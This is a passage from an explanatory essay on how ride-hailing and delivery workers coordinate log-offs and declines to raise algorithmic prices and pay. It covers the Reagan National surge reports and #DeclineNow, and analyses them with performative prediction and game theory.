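# How workers game pricing, rating and dispatch algorithms, and what this shows about performative prediction

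## Background: models that change behaviour, and platforms that manage work by algorithm

Performative prediction is the study of predictive models whose use changes the behaviour they predict. Its best-known special case, strategic classification, concerns people who alter a model's inputs to get a better decision. Gig workers, who take jobs one at a time through apps such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash, deal with automated pricing, rating and job assignment every day, and some have learned how to influence the results.

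Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, wait for passengers in a car park at Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington. Several times a night, according to WJLA's local television report *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, they switched off their apps together for a minute or two. With no drivers showing as available, fares rose, and the drivers switched back on to take the higher price. *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport* (Youn, 2019), published by ABC News, quotes one of the drivers: "They surge $10, $12, sometimes $19."

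The pricing system's count was correct, since no driver was available for those two minutes. But the count was no longer evidence that the area was short of drivers, as it usually is. Anyone who trains a model on people faces the same difficulty of working out what they can still learn from the data once those people react to the model.

### Performative prediction

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 with a mathematical argument. Let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast ŷ, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line on which outcome and forecast are equal, so at least one forecast comes true after publication.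 The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, revised 2025) traces the modern theory back to this exchange.

Machine learning had mostly left the problem alone until Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave it a general form. In ordinary supervised learning a model has parameters θ, and a loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly it does on a data point z, which combines a person's features with an outcome. The trainer looks for the θ with the lowest average loss on data from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed D with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that arises when the model with parameters θ is in use. The natural measure of a model is then its performative risk, the expected loss on the data it produces itself:

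PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

The map can represent many mechanisms. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. A navigation service that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto it until it clogs, so the prediction is self-negating. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses the traffic example, in which nobody is trying to fool anyone, to show that the theory covers more than deliberate gaming. The basic map also has no memory, so the same model produces the same data whenever the institution deploys it. That is a strong simplification for workers who swap advice and learn over months how to read an app.

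A model whose data depend on its deployment can be good in two senses. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on distribution D. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over all θ. It is then the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if it minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ, so it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

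These can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. Each case has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1. The chance that the outcome is 1 is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the natural link between feature and outcome and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect on the outcome. The model predicts ½ + θX, and the loss is the squared error. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a trainer who fits the model to data from before deployment picks θ = 0.2. Once that model is in use, the link strengthens to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, so retraining gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, and so on towards the stable value, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value, the model predicts a 75% chance for cases with X = +1, and the outcome is 1 in 75% of them.

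The optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. At this value, the model predicts an 83% chance when the true chance after deployment is 77%, so retraining would lower the value. Its loss is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.1875), because its more extreme predictions push outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two sources of success by splitting the performative risk. If φ is the model now in use, then

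PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the bracket falls when the trainer fits current data better, which is ordinary learning. The term in the bracket falls when the new model moves people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which is called steering. How far a platform can steer depends on its performative power, which is how much it can change participants' behaviour by changing its algorithm.

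Stability is much easier to check than optimality. A company can collect data under its current model, fit a new one, and see whether the new one does any better. To check optimality, it would need the data that every other model would have produced, which it has never seen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable point to an echo chamber, because nothing the company observes there contradicts its model, even if a much better one exists. Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable point depends on the shape of the loss and on how strongly the population responds.

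### Strategic classification

Perdomo and colleagues do not specify why people respond to a model as they do. In strategic classification, people respond to get a better decision from it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a university chose students by the number of books at home, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads.

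They turn this into a game between an institution, which they name Jury, and a person, whom they name Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a rule f, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features. Contestant starts with features x and may change them to y at a manipulation cost c(x, y). Contestant picks the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y).

This choice is the person's best response, the behaviour with the highest payoff given the rule and what others do. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a rejected person changes features only if they can reach an accepted set of features at a cost below 2. Jury aims to classify people correctly according to their original features, and it chooses f knowing how they will respond. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits and the other then reacts.

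As an invented example, suppose the university wants students from homes with at least 50 books, admission is worth 2 to a family, and each extra book costs the family 0.05 on the same scale. If the university sets its cut-off at 50, every family with 11 to 49 books will buy enough to get in, since even 39 books cost only 1.95. If it anticipates this and sets the cut-off at 89, a family with 50 books will still buy the 39 it needs, but a family with 49 will not, because 40 books cost 2, as much as admission is worth. The university again admits the right students, but every family with 50 to 88 books now has to buy more to get a place it already deserved. Later researchers named this harm social burden.

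Finding the best rule is rarely this simple. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where, as with buying books, each state has its own cost regardless of how a person reached it. For general cost functions, they prove that even finding a good approximation to the best rule is NP-hard.

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction in which everyone in the population plays a best response to the rule, and the distribution map links each rule to the features that result. It adds assumptions about people, four of which matter for workers on platforms.

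*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) describes a key assumption throughout the literature, which is that people know the classifier exactly. Hardt and colleagues made this assumption because they regarded secrecy as a weak defence, since details leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. But someone can infer that a price rises when fewer drivers are available and still be far from knowing the formula.

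In the original game, people act alone because each person's result depends only on the published rule and their own features. A family's result doesn't depend on how many books the neighbours buy, so families gain nothing by coordinating. Surge pricing is different because one driver in a hundred who logs off barely changes the number of drivers available, so drivers would need to log off together to raise the price.

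In the standard model, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe it, everyone is perfectly rational and strategises in the same way, so the theorist can study one representative agent. The model's results can be fragile. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite 2021 work by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues, who found that stable points can vanish once some fraction of the population does not act strategically.

Hardt and colleagues assume that the costs of manipulation are known, because the classifier's designer needs the cost function to work out who will change their features and by how much. They tested the effect of errors in the assumed costs using spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. Their method beat a standard classifier even when those costs were well off, as long as some gaming took place. Perdomo and colleagues do not use a cost function and assume only a limit on how far the data can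 shift when the model changes.

### What the platforms' systems take in and put out

Surge pricing raises fares when few drivers are available relative to ride requests. Uber says the main inputs are driver availability and rider demand, counted in real time within small zones, and that forecasts of market conditions also play a part. Much of this could be a fixed rule, a formula that reacts to live inputs but that nobody re-estimates from them. Forecasts more often come from a learned model, whose parameters a company fits to past data and may refit. The difference matters because the central results on performative prediction concern models that learn from data they have influenced.

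Uber's *How surge pricing works* explains that drivers see a multiplier, an added sum, or a total fare that includes the surge, depending on the city. *Driver Surge Pricing* (Garg and Nazerzadeh, 2019) compares the designs, using map labels such as "1.6x" and "$7.8". The multiplier turns a $10 fare into $16 and a $30 fare into $48. The added sum turns the same fares into $17.80 and $37.80, so short trips gain proportionally more. The paper sets out the theory behind Uber's move from multipliers to added sums, and one of its two authors worked at Uber.

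Drivers also see a heatmap of where prices are surging, and it changes where they go. An outage once hid the map from some of Uber's drivers in ten large cities, which let researchers compare them with drivers who could still see it. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver Partners* reports that seeing the map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. The accidental outage provides better evidence than a simple correlation would, but only about short-run effects. The company wants this kind of performativity, because drivers who follow the map to a shortage end it.

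After each Uber trip, the rider and driver can rate each other from one to five stars. According to Uber's *How star ratings work*, a driver's score is the average of the last 500 ratings from riders. Uber drops low ratings that riders give because of traffic, price or other things outside the driver's control. Slides that Uber (2023) prepared for officials in Minnesota give 4.5 as the minimum for Minneapolis and St Paul, and list ratings alongside warnings and deactivation, the industry's word for removal from the app. Because the average covers 500 ratings, a driver with otherwise perfect scores would need 63 one-star ratings to fall below 4.5.

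Dispatch is the system that decides which worker is offered which job, and at what pay. Its basic inputs are the locations of workers and customers and which workers are free, but it can also use a worker's record. Common Dreams (2025), drawing on a Human Rights Watch investigation, reported that the number and profitability of the offers workers get often depend on customer ratings, punctual delivery and how many offers they accept. Workers have a short time to accept each offer. Business Insider's *Uber's internal charts show how its driver-rating system actually works* reported that, around 2014, Uber drivers had 15 seconds to accept a request before it went to someone else, and that Uber told them to accept more than 80% of requests. Uber told the Washington station WUSA9 that drivers now see the pay and destination before they decide.

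Workers rarely know how these inputs combine. Human Rights Watch's *US Major Companies Violate Gig Workers' Rights* (2025) found that six of the seven American platforms it examined use algorithms with opaque rules to assign jobs and set pay.

### Why workers can log off or decline

Most platforms classify their workers as independent contractors, who have some freedom over when to work and which jobs to take, whereas an employee who walked off for two minutes at the busiest time of the evening could expect a reprimand. In the United States, whether a worker is a contractor or an employee depends largely on control. The Department of Labor proposed a new test in February 2026. Its two core factors are how much control the employer has and whether the worker has a real opportunity for profit or loss (Gregston, 2026, *DOL proposes independent contractor rule to replace Biden-era standard*).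 A company that fixed its drivers' hours and forbade them to refuse a trip would strengthen the case that it was their employer.

The companies advertise flexibility, and they have to accept how workers use it. Garg and Nazerzadeh assume in their model that a driver can turn down a trip without penalty, and note that this was Uber's practice at the time. Human Rights Watch argues that the companies misclassify workers whom they in fact control. If future offers depend on past acceptance, a driver can lose money by refusing a trip even when the contract sets no penalty. This makes the manipulation cost in the theory hard to determine for both drivers and researchers.

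The law may also change how much workers know. The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives people who work through apps a right to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts the number of these workers in the EU at about 43 million. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, 2026). In June 2026, the International Labour Organization adopted a global treaty that also covers algorithmic management (Human Rights Watch, *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work*, 2026). Where such measures take effect, the assumption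 that people know the rule becomes easier to defend.

### When one worker's payoff depends on the others

A driver gains little by logging off alone. When drivers log off together, this is called algorithmic collective action, in which a group coordinates a change in its behaviour or data with the aim of shifting an algorithm's output. Two ideas from game theory help explain when such coordination lasts.

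A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each person, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. In a car park full of drivers, everyone staying online can be such an equilibrium even if every driver would prefer a surge, because a driver who logs off alone doesn't change the price and may miss a fare.

Free riding means benefiting from a group effort without contributing to it. A driver who stays online while the others log off can take the first fare as the price starts to rise, but each driver who does this adds to the count of available cars and shrinks the surge for the rest. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a long line of research on such incentives since Mancur Olson's 1965 work, and say that these incentives still need to be studied in predictive systems.

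## Logging off together to raise surge prices

Drivers were discussing joint log-offs well before reporters visited Reagan National. To study how Uber drivers cope with being managed by software, Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, interviewed drivers in London and New York and read 1,012 posts on UberPeople, a drivers' forum. They sorted the drivers' tactics into guessing what the system was doing, resisting it, switching to rival apps, and gaming it, which included joint log-offs. A University of Warwick press release from August 2017 quotes one driver urging others, "Guys stay logged off until surge." When someone warned that Uber would find out, the driver replied that the company already knew, because it happened every week.

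A forum post is good evidence that somebody proposed a log-off but much weaker evidence that it worked. Neither interviews nor posts can show how many drivers complied or how the price then changed. Zalmanson later told ABC News that the team had found "some incidents" in which drivers tried to create a shortage by avoiding certain areas, as Youn reports. Solman (2017), in *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing*, retold the forum exchanges for the American broadcaster PBS and called such material "anecdata".

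Organising online is also hard. A driver at home in London cannot see whether anyone else has logged off, and any driver who reads the appeal can free-ride by staying logged on to earn the surge fares.

### Reagan National Airport, 2019

According to WJLA, 120 to 150 drivers filled the car park at Reagan National, sometimes for hours, ahead of the evening rush. They knew the flight times, and one driver told the station that they all switched off about five minutes before planes landed. According to Gizmodo's *Are Uber and Lyft Drivers Gaming Surge Pricing*, one of them watched the price and signalled when to come back online. The travel blog Live and Let's Fly, which quoted the interviews, reported a driver's claim that "100 percent" took part, though nobody seems to have verified this.

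Airports suit this kind of coordination. Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, described a waiting lot where drivers join a virtual queue in the app and lose their place if they drive out, so they sit near one another for a long time with little to do. They check the app's information on arriving flights, and often a flight-tracking service too, so they have a good idea of when the next passengers will want cars and can talk about it while they wait.

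The drivers complained about pay, telling WJLA that Uber kept 35% to 40% of the money. On 8 May 2019, shortly before WJLA's report, drivers around the world had switched off their apps for part or all of the day to protest low pay and their lack of employee status. Lyft responded that most of its drivers earned an average of $20 an hour. In Salon's *Uber is upset that its underpaid drivers are gaming the app*, a spokeswoman for the Independent Drivers Guild said that drivers in Washington made as little as $5. The two figures may not be comparable, since drivers pay for their own cars and fuel.

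Passengers paid an extra $5 to $19 a fare, according to Gizmodo, and some presumably waited longer or found another way home. The Warwick press release notes that a surge lets Uber charge more while also raising the drivers' share, so Uber may have made money from manipulated surges at the risk of annoying its customers.

Lyft called the practice fraudulent and said it could lead to deactivation. Uber told ABC News it was "neither widespread or permissible" and that technical safeguards helped prevent it. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, did not deny the log-offs and said drivers were working together within the companies' terms.

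In a second report by WJLA, drivers from other parts of the country described the same tactic. Some drivers on Reddit called it "Surge Club" and were annoyed that the secret was out. Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares through Surge Club* shows that the claim of nationwide use rested on drivers' accounts, including one from the host of a YouTube channel about driving. WJLA found no evidence of the tactic at Dulles or Baltimore-Washington, the area's other two major airports. The same apps served those airports, so low pay and a surge formula were evidently not enough by themselves to cause log-offs on a scale reporters could find.

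In its reply to the second report, Uber added that it can be hard to tell a natural surge from a manipulated one. This weakens its earlier statement, because if Uber has trouble recognising manipulated surges, it cannot be sure how common they are. Zalmanson thought that only Uber could detect them with near certainty.

### The game between two drivers

Every driver in the car park had a reason to stay online while the others logged off. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, used game theory to work out when that temptation is enough to keep everyone online.

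They divide a fare into a base cost, which depends on the distance and duration of the trip, and a surge fee. Uber does not publish its surge formula, so they assume a simple one. Let S be the number of drivers online, D the number of customers and m the largest possible surge fee. The fare is then

p(S, D) = p_base, if S ≥ D

p(S, D) = p_base + m × (D − S)/D, if S < D.

There is no surge fee while enough drivers are online. Below that level, the fee grows with the share of customers who have no driver, and it reaches its maximum, m, when no drivers are online.

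Two drivers now compete for D customers, where D is an average between 1 and 2 and each driver can serve one customer. A driver can stay online or go offline for a moment. Schröder and colleagues assume that an offline driver can come back and accept a customer before the algorithm lowers the price again. This gives the following average earnings:

- If both stay online, they share the customers at the base fare, and each earns D/2 × p_base.
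- If only one goes offline, the fare rises to p(1, D). The online driver is sure of a customer at that fare. The other gets one with probability D − 1, and so earns (D − 1) × p(1, D).
- If both go offline, they return to share the customers at the highest fare, and each earns D/2 × (p_base + m).

The kind of game drivers face depends on demand and the size of the surge. The table shows each driver's average earnings when the base fare is $10.

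| Demand | Largest surge | Both online | Both offline | Online alone | Offline alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $5 | $6.00 | $9.00 | $10.83 | $2.17 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | $10 | $7.50 | $15.00 | $13.33 | $6.67 | Stag hunt |
| 1.9 | $10 | $9.50 | $19.00 | $14.74 | $13.26 | Going offline always pays |

Suppose demand is 1.2 and the maximum surge is $5. If both drivers stay online, each has a 60% chance of a $10 fare, worth $6.00 on average. If both go offline, each has a 60% chance of a $15 fare, worth $9.00. If only one goes offline, the fare is 10 + 5 × 0.2/1.2 = $10.83. The online driver is certain to get a fare at that price, while the offline driver has a 20% chance of one, worth $2.17.

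A driver in this position earns more by staying online, whatever the other does. If the other is online, the driver earns $6.00 online and $2.17 offline. If the other is offline, the driver earns $10.83 online and $9.00 offline. Both therefore stay online and earn $6.00, although each would earn $9.00 if both logged off. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two suspects each gain by betraying the other but end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. Promising each other to log off is unlikely to help, because each driver earns more by breaking the promise even if the other keeps it.

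With demand of 1.5 and a largest surge of $10, a single log-off raises the fare to 10 + 10 × 0.5/1.5 = $13.33. If both drivers log off, each earns 0.75 × 20 = $15.00, so neither gains by staying online alone for $13.33. If both stay online, each earns 0.75 × 10 = $7.50, so neither gains by logging off alone for 0.5 × 13.33 = $6.67. Both outcomes are therefore stable, which makes the game a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help, while each can catch a hare alone.

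In a stag hunt, a driver's best choice depends on how likely they think the other driver is to log off. With these numbers, logging off is the better bet if they put that chance above one in three. (At exactly one in three, both choices are worth $9.44.) Talking in a car park can be enough to make drivers that confident. In the prisoner's dilemma, a driver would do better by staying online however confident they were that the other would log off.

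When demand is 1.9 and the largest surge is again $10, there are almost enough customers for both drivers, so waiting carries little risk. If one driver logs off, the fare rises to 10 + 10 × 0.9/1.9 = $14.74. That driver has a 90% chance of getting it, for an expected $13.26, compared with 0.95 × 10 = $9.50 if both stay online. If the other driver is already offline, logging off too raises expected earnings from $14.74 to 0.95 × 20 = $19.00. Each driver therefore does better by logging off whatever the other does, so both go offline without needing an agreement.

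The stag hunt also creates a difficulty for performative prediction, because the distribution map gives only one distribution of data for each model. In the stag hunt, the same price formula, drivers and customers can produce two distributions, one with both drivers online and one with both offline. The outcome depends on what the drivers expect of each other, so someone who knew the formula and every driver's costs still could not predict it.

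### From two drivers to a full car park

A car park with more than a hundred waiting drivers has far more drivers than immediate customers. In the two-driver game, low demand leads to a prisoner's dilemma unless the surge is large. Schröder and colleagues also find that lower demand makes cooperation harder to organise in larger groups. A log-off therefore looks hard to sustain at Reagan National, at least among drivers who meet only once. Drivers who meet several times a night have more reason to cooperate, because if one of them cheats, the others may refuse to log off the next time.

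Schröder and colleagues extend the game to N drivers and N customers, and let demand respond to price. If D customers would ride at the base fare, the number who ride at fare p is

D′ = D × (1 − δ × (p − p_base)),

where δ is the share of customers whom each extra dollar puts off. When δ is zero, demand is inelastic and everyone pays whatever the app charges, like a business traveller with an expense account. The larger δ is, the more elastic the demand.

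Suppose the base fare is $10, the largest surge is $20 and each extra dollar deters 3% of customers. If one of 120 drivers logs off, the fare rises by $20/120, or about 17 cents. The drivers as a group earn the most when the surge is $11.67, which requires 58% of them to be offline. At that fare 65% of customers still ride, so drivers earn an average of 0.65 × $21.67 = $14.08, compared with $10 if nobody had logged off.

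The gain is very uneven. A driver who stays online is sure of a $21.67 fare. Those who log off create the surge, but they then compete for the remaining customers and have a 40% chance of a fare. Their expected earnings are $8.67, less than the $10 they would have made without the surge. Cooperation can last only if drivers take turns or share the money, or if the game changes so that they lose less by logging off.

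Schröder and colleagues simulated drivers taking turns to log off at a car park loosely based on Reagan National, with 160 drivers, two ride requests a minute and round trips of about half an hour. Around 100 drivers were waiting at any time, and the surge began when fewer than 60 of them were online. The base fare was $16 and the largest surge was $20. Drivers who never logged off earned an average of $12.07 an hour. When each driver went offline for at most 20 minutes, and joined only one log-off per ride, the average rose to $13.64, a gain of 13%, and no driver earned less than $12.98. Drivers willing to stay offline indefinitely averaged $14.43, but the lowest earner among them made only $11.23.

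Prices in the simulation rose in short, regular spikes, much like Uber's evening fares at the airport. This likeness is limited evidence because the researchers set the 20-minute limit themselves, which fixed the length of the spikes, and chose some of the other values from a range that produces surges. The simulation shows that simple incentives could create the pattern, but other causes could too.

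The simulated price also reacts instantly when a driver comes back online, so the drivers who log off to create a surge don't profit from it, but those who stay online do. In the two-driver game, the price falls after a delay, so everyone can return and take the higher fare first. A driver at Reagan National said that "everyone will get the surge", which fits the game with the delay. A slow algorithm makes logging off more attractive, because the drivers who do it can collect some of the higher fares themselves.

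### Traces in Uber's prices

Schröder and colleagues looked for log-offs in real data by requesting fares from Uber's price interface every 2 to 30 seconds. Between 31 May and 25 June 2019, they collected about 28 million estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. Sixty-three routes began at airports, 39 at ordinary places within a city, 23 at convention centres and 12 at train stations. They observed each location for three to seven days.

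At Reagan National on 4 June, prices surged for long periods during the morning and evening rush hours, as expected when slow traffic keeps drivers busy for longer and leaves fewer of them free. But between about seven in the evening and three in the morning, prices repeatedly rose by about $10 for around 20 minutes at a time, even though traffic had cleared and the base cost was steady.

The researchers checked whether passengers could have caused these spikes. They recorded every landing and the number of seats on each aircraft, and compared arrivals with the surge fee between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m. The strongest correlation was 0.31, with the surge following arrivals by five minutes, which means that arrivals account for roughly a tenth of the variation in the fee. On other days the correlation reached about 0.39. Taxi records from 2017 also showed fairly constant demand through the day, at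 least from Monday to Wednesday. Uber's premium service, Uber Black, had almost no surges at the airport on 4 June, which also counts against a general rush of passengers, though Black has its own drivers and richer customers.

This is decent evidence that supply drove the evening spikes, but it does not fit the drivers' story perfectly. If they switched off just before planes landed, surges should show some link to arrivals. That link might be faint partly because planes landed at a median interval of two minutes, so almost any moment in the evening was five minutes before some landing. WJLA also described log-offs of a minute or two, much shorter than the 20-minute spikes. Uber could check both points against its own records of when drivers were online.

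For the other locations, Schröder and colleagues looked for the same pattern in prices alone. They divided each fare by its base cost and measured how much the result changed from one minute to the next. They then separated the changes into three parts:

- minutes in which the price did not change at all;
- small, slow changes, which come from traffic and from rounding, with a typical size of about 0.3% of the base cost;
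- large, fast changes, which come from the surge fee, with a typical size of about 5% of the base cost.

The size of the fast price changes shows how strong a location's surges are, and their share of all price changes shows how frequent the surges are. Brussels and Johannesburg had no real surge activity. San Francisco's airport had strong but infrequent surges. Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, Chennai and two sites in New York had surges about as strong and as frequent as Reagan National's. Schröder and colleagues consider artificial shortages likely in these six places, but they acknowledge that the prices do not directly prove it.

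The researchers are right to be cautious, because they never observed how many drivers were online at any location. They call the shortages at Reagan National confirmed on the basis of WJLA's reporting, but cite no such report for the other six places. The 137 routes also formed a continuous range rather than separate groups with and without suspicious surges. A wider selection of similar locations in the appendix includes Los Angeles and Lisbon, where the researchers did not find strong, frequent surges when they looked at the price curves.

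All 12 train stations had large, fast price changes, but Schröder and colleagues note that these could have an innocent cause, because a train releases many passengers who all want a car at once. One of the two New York sites on the list was a station. The resemblance to Reagan National is a good reason for Uber or a city regulator to check driver numbers in these places, but it does not justify accusing anyone.

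### Why a cap on surge can fail

Uber responded to the reports from Reagan National by capping the surge fee there. Schröder and colleagues attribute the equal height of the evening spikes to this cap. Drivers said surges had sometimes reached $19 before the cap, whereas the spikes recorded in June all stopped at about $10. The cap evidently made the surges smaller but did not end them. It is unknown whether they became more or less frequent, because the researchers began recording only after the story broke.

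In their model, a cap on surge prices can encourage log-offs, but when demand is inelastic it discourages them. At demand of 1.2, for instance, a cap of $10 creates a stag hunt, in which two drivers who trust each other can both log off and earn $12.00. Cutting the cap to $5 restores the prisoner's dilemma, and both stay online.

If demand is elastic, a high surge drives customers away, and the driver who logged off is most likely to be left without a fare. Suppose there are two drivers and two customers, the base fare is $10, and each extra dollar reduces demand by 3% of its original level. The surge adds $10 if one driver logs off and $20 if both do. If one logs off, the fare rises to $20 and the average number of customers falls to 2 × (1 − 0.03 × 10) = 1.4. The online driver takes one customer, so the other earns an average of 0.4 × 20 = $8.00, less than the $10 from staying online. If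 both log off, the fare rises to $30, an average of 0.8 customers remain, and each driver earns 0.4 × 30 = $12.00. But either driver could earn $20 by staying online while the other logs off, so both stay online.

If the surge is capped at $5, one log-off raises the fare to only $12.50, and 1.85 customers remain. The offline driver earns 0.85 × 12.50 = $10.63, slightly more than the $10 from staying online. If both drivers log off, the fare is $15, 1.7 customers remain, and each driver earns 0.85 × 15 = $12.75, compared with $12.50 for staying online alone. Each driver now earns more by logging off, whatever the other does, because the capped surge doesn't drive away too many customers.

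Larger groups can get around a surge cap by having more drivers log off. In the earlier example, with a cap of $20, the group earned most with 58% of drivers offline. If the company lowers the cap to $14, the group can produce the same $21.67 fare with 83% offline. Drivers also give up less by logging off, because an offline driver now earns $12.57 on average instead of $8.67.

So far this section has considered how often drivers log off, not how much passengers lose. A cap below $11.67 would prevent the group in this example from reaching its preferred price, and a cap of zero would remove any gain from logging off. In the two-driver example, the $5 cap causes a log-off that would not otherwise have happened, but it also limits passengers' losses to $5 a ride. Schröder and colleagues write that a cap is "not an effective response", but they are judging it as a way to stop artificial shortages.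 It may still have saved passengers at Reagan National money.

The argument also depends on how strongly customers react to price, which Schröder and colleagues did not measure at the airport. They suggest that people have fewer alternatives late in the evening, when public transport is scarce. That would make demand less elastic during the hours when the spikes occurred, and in their model a cap should then discourage log-offs. As remedies, they prefer shared rides, which reduce the number of cars that passengers need, and better public transport, which gives passengers an alternative when the price rises.

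### Reports since 2019

Drivers' groups have continued to promote the idea. In *Once Upon a Lack of Surge*, Moore (2023), the president of the Californian drivers' organisation Rideshare Drivers United, tells of drivers at a large California airport who honk their horns and switch off their apps on a Friday afternoon. A $5 surge appears within ten minutes and a $25 surge twenty minutes later. Moore calls the story a fairy tale, so it is not evidence that this happened. The honking is nevertheless a practical solution to the stag hunt, since every driver in the car park can hear that the others are joining in. The drivers in the story also complain that passengers are already paying surge prices and that the company keeps the money. If so, a log-off would have to change what the company pays its drivers as well as what it charges its passengers.

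The airport stoppages that made the news in 2025 and 2026 were open strikes. In April 2025, a group called Ride Share United organised one at Houston's George Bush Intercontinental Airport to demand fair pay, transparency and safety, according to KPRC's *No rideshare?* (2025). The drivers said they would sit in the waiting lot, and one caller told the station that getting an Uber was taking longer. In July 2026, drivers for Uber's official service at Prague airport went on strike over pay and what they considered unfair allocation of jobs, according to Novinky.cz's *Řidiči Uber Airport stávkují*.

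Drivers who log off to strike want publicity and are trying to make the company negotiate. Those who log off to trigger a surge want the algorithm to raise the price within minutes, and they gain nothing from being noticed. The lack of recent news about covert log-offs is therefore weak evidence that they have stopped.

Some drivers hold out for higher fares without coordinating with others. Sergio Avedian stays online at the Los Angeles airport waiting lot, where some drivers wait up to 90 minutes for their first ride of the day, and turns down low offers until a better one arrives. The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup* calls this strategy "decline and recline".

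## Declining jobs to raise the pay offered

Some drivers turn down low offers on their own, as Avedian does at Los Angeles airport. Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, who delivered for DoorDash in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, wanted all drivers to do it together. According to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021), they had noticed that when one driver declined a delivery, the app offered it to another for slightly more money. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow and urged members to reject any delivery that paid less than $7. The lowest offers at the time were $3. By April 2021 the group had 40,000 members.

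Drivers on forums often put the increase at $0.25 per refusal. If they are right, the app is running a reverse auction, in which the pay rises until someone accepts the job. Unlike a joint log-off, which raises the fare for every driver in the area, a refusal raises the pay on only one order, so a driver who declines it at $4.00 gains nothing if a colleague takes it at $4.25.

The group therefore needed discipline. Its moderators suspended members who questioned the $7 minimum, and one former moderator claims to have suspended hundreds. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies gig work, told Bloomberg News that the shaming might have contributed to any success the group had, because people rarely stick to such actions without some penalty for abandoning them. The penalty was weak, though, because a driver whom the moderators had removed from a Facebook group could still accept $4 orders.

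Other drivers objected to the rule itself. Amy Lee, who delivered near Dallas and blogged about gig work, argued that one national minimum made little sense when living costs and order numbers vary so much by place. In Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*, a member of the group said that $7 was only a floor, and that a driver might accept it for a two-mile trip but not a ten-mile one.

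DoorDash responded more mildly than Lyft had to the log-offs. It said drivers were always free to reject orders, but that coordinated declining slowed deliveries.

### Does a refusal raise the pay?

DoorDash does not publish its pay formula, but it confirms part of the drivers' theory. *How Dasher Pay Works* says base pay ranges from $2 to more than $10, depending on the time, distance and desirability of the job, and is higher for offers that are "less popular with Dashers". The company could be raising the pay on an order each time a driver refuses it, as #DeclineNow assumed. It could also be setting higher pay from the start for the kinds of order that drivers have refused in the past, in which case refusals today might raise pay on similar orders later.

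There is better evidence that pay rises when nobody takes an order. *Pricing with Tips in Three-Sided Delivery Platforms* (Gonczarowski, Ma and Parkes, 2025) reports that Instacart, a grocery delivery app, and DoorDash add a "Pay Boost" when an order has gone unaccepted for a long time. On Instacart, the boost can reach $12 on top of base pay of around $4, and the company pays for it.

In Britain, the activist James Farrar wrote in 2023 that he had refused a Deliveroo job for 90 minutes while the offer rose from £6.04 to £9.20, an increase of 52%. This is one person's account of one order. Deliveroo's *How are fees calculated?* lists the time of day and temporary boosts among the factors that determine a fee, and either could have changed in that time. If refusals did cause the rise, Farrar could bring it about without an organised group as long as no other rider was willing to take the job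 for less.

### A model of the $7 rule

Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Decline Now*, built a mathematical model of the campaign to find out who gains from it and when. It covers only low-paying orders, and uses these quantities:

- Base pay, r, is $4. This is the first offer on every order.
- The increment, δ, is $0.25. The app adds this after each refusal.
- The threshold, τ, is $7. Participants decline anything lower, while everyone else accepts any offer.
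- The share of all drivers who take part is α.
- There are N drivers. One order arrives each minute, so n = 60 an hour, and each delivery keeps a driver busy for b = 30 minutes.
- Each delivery costs the driver $3.60, for six miles at $0.60 a mile.

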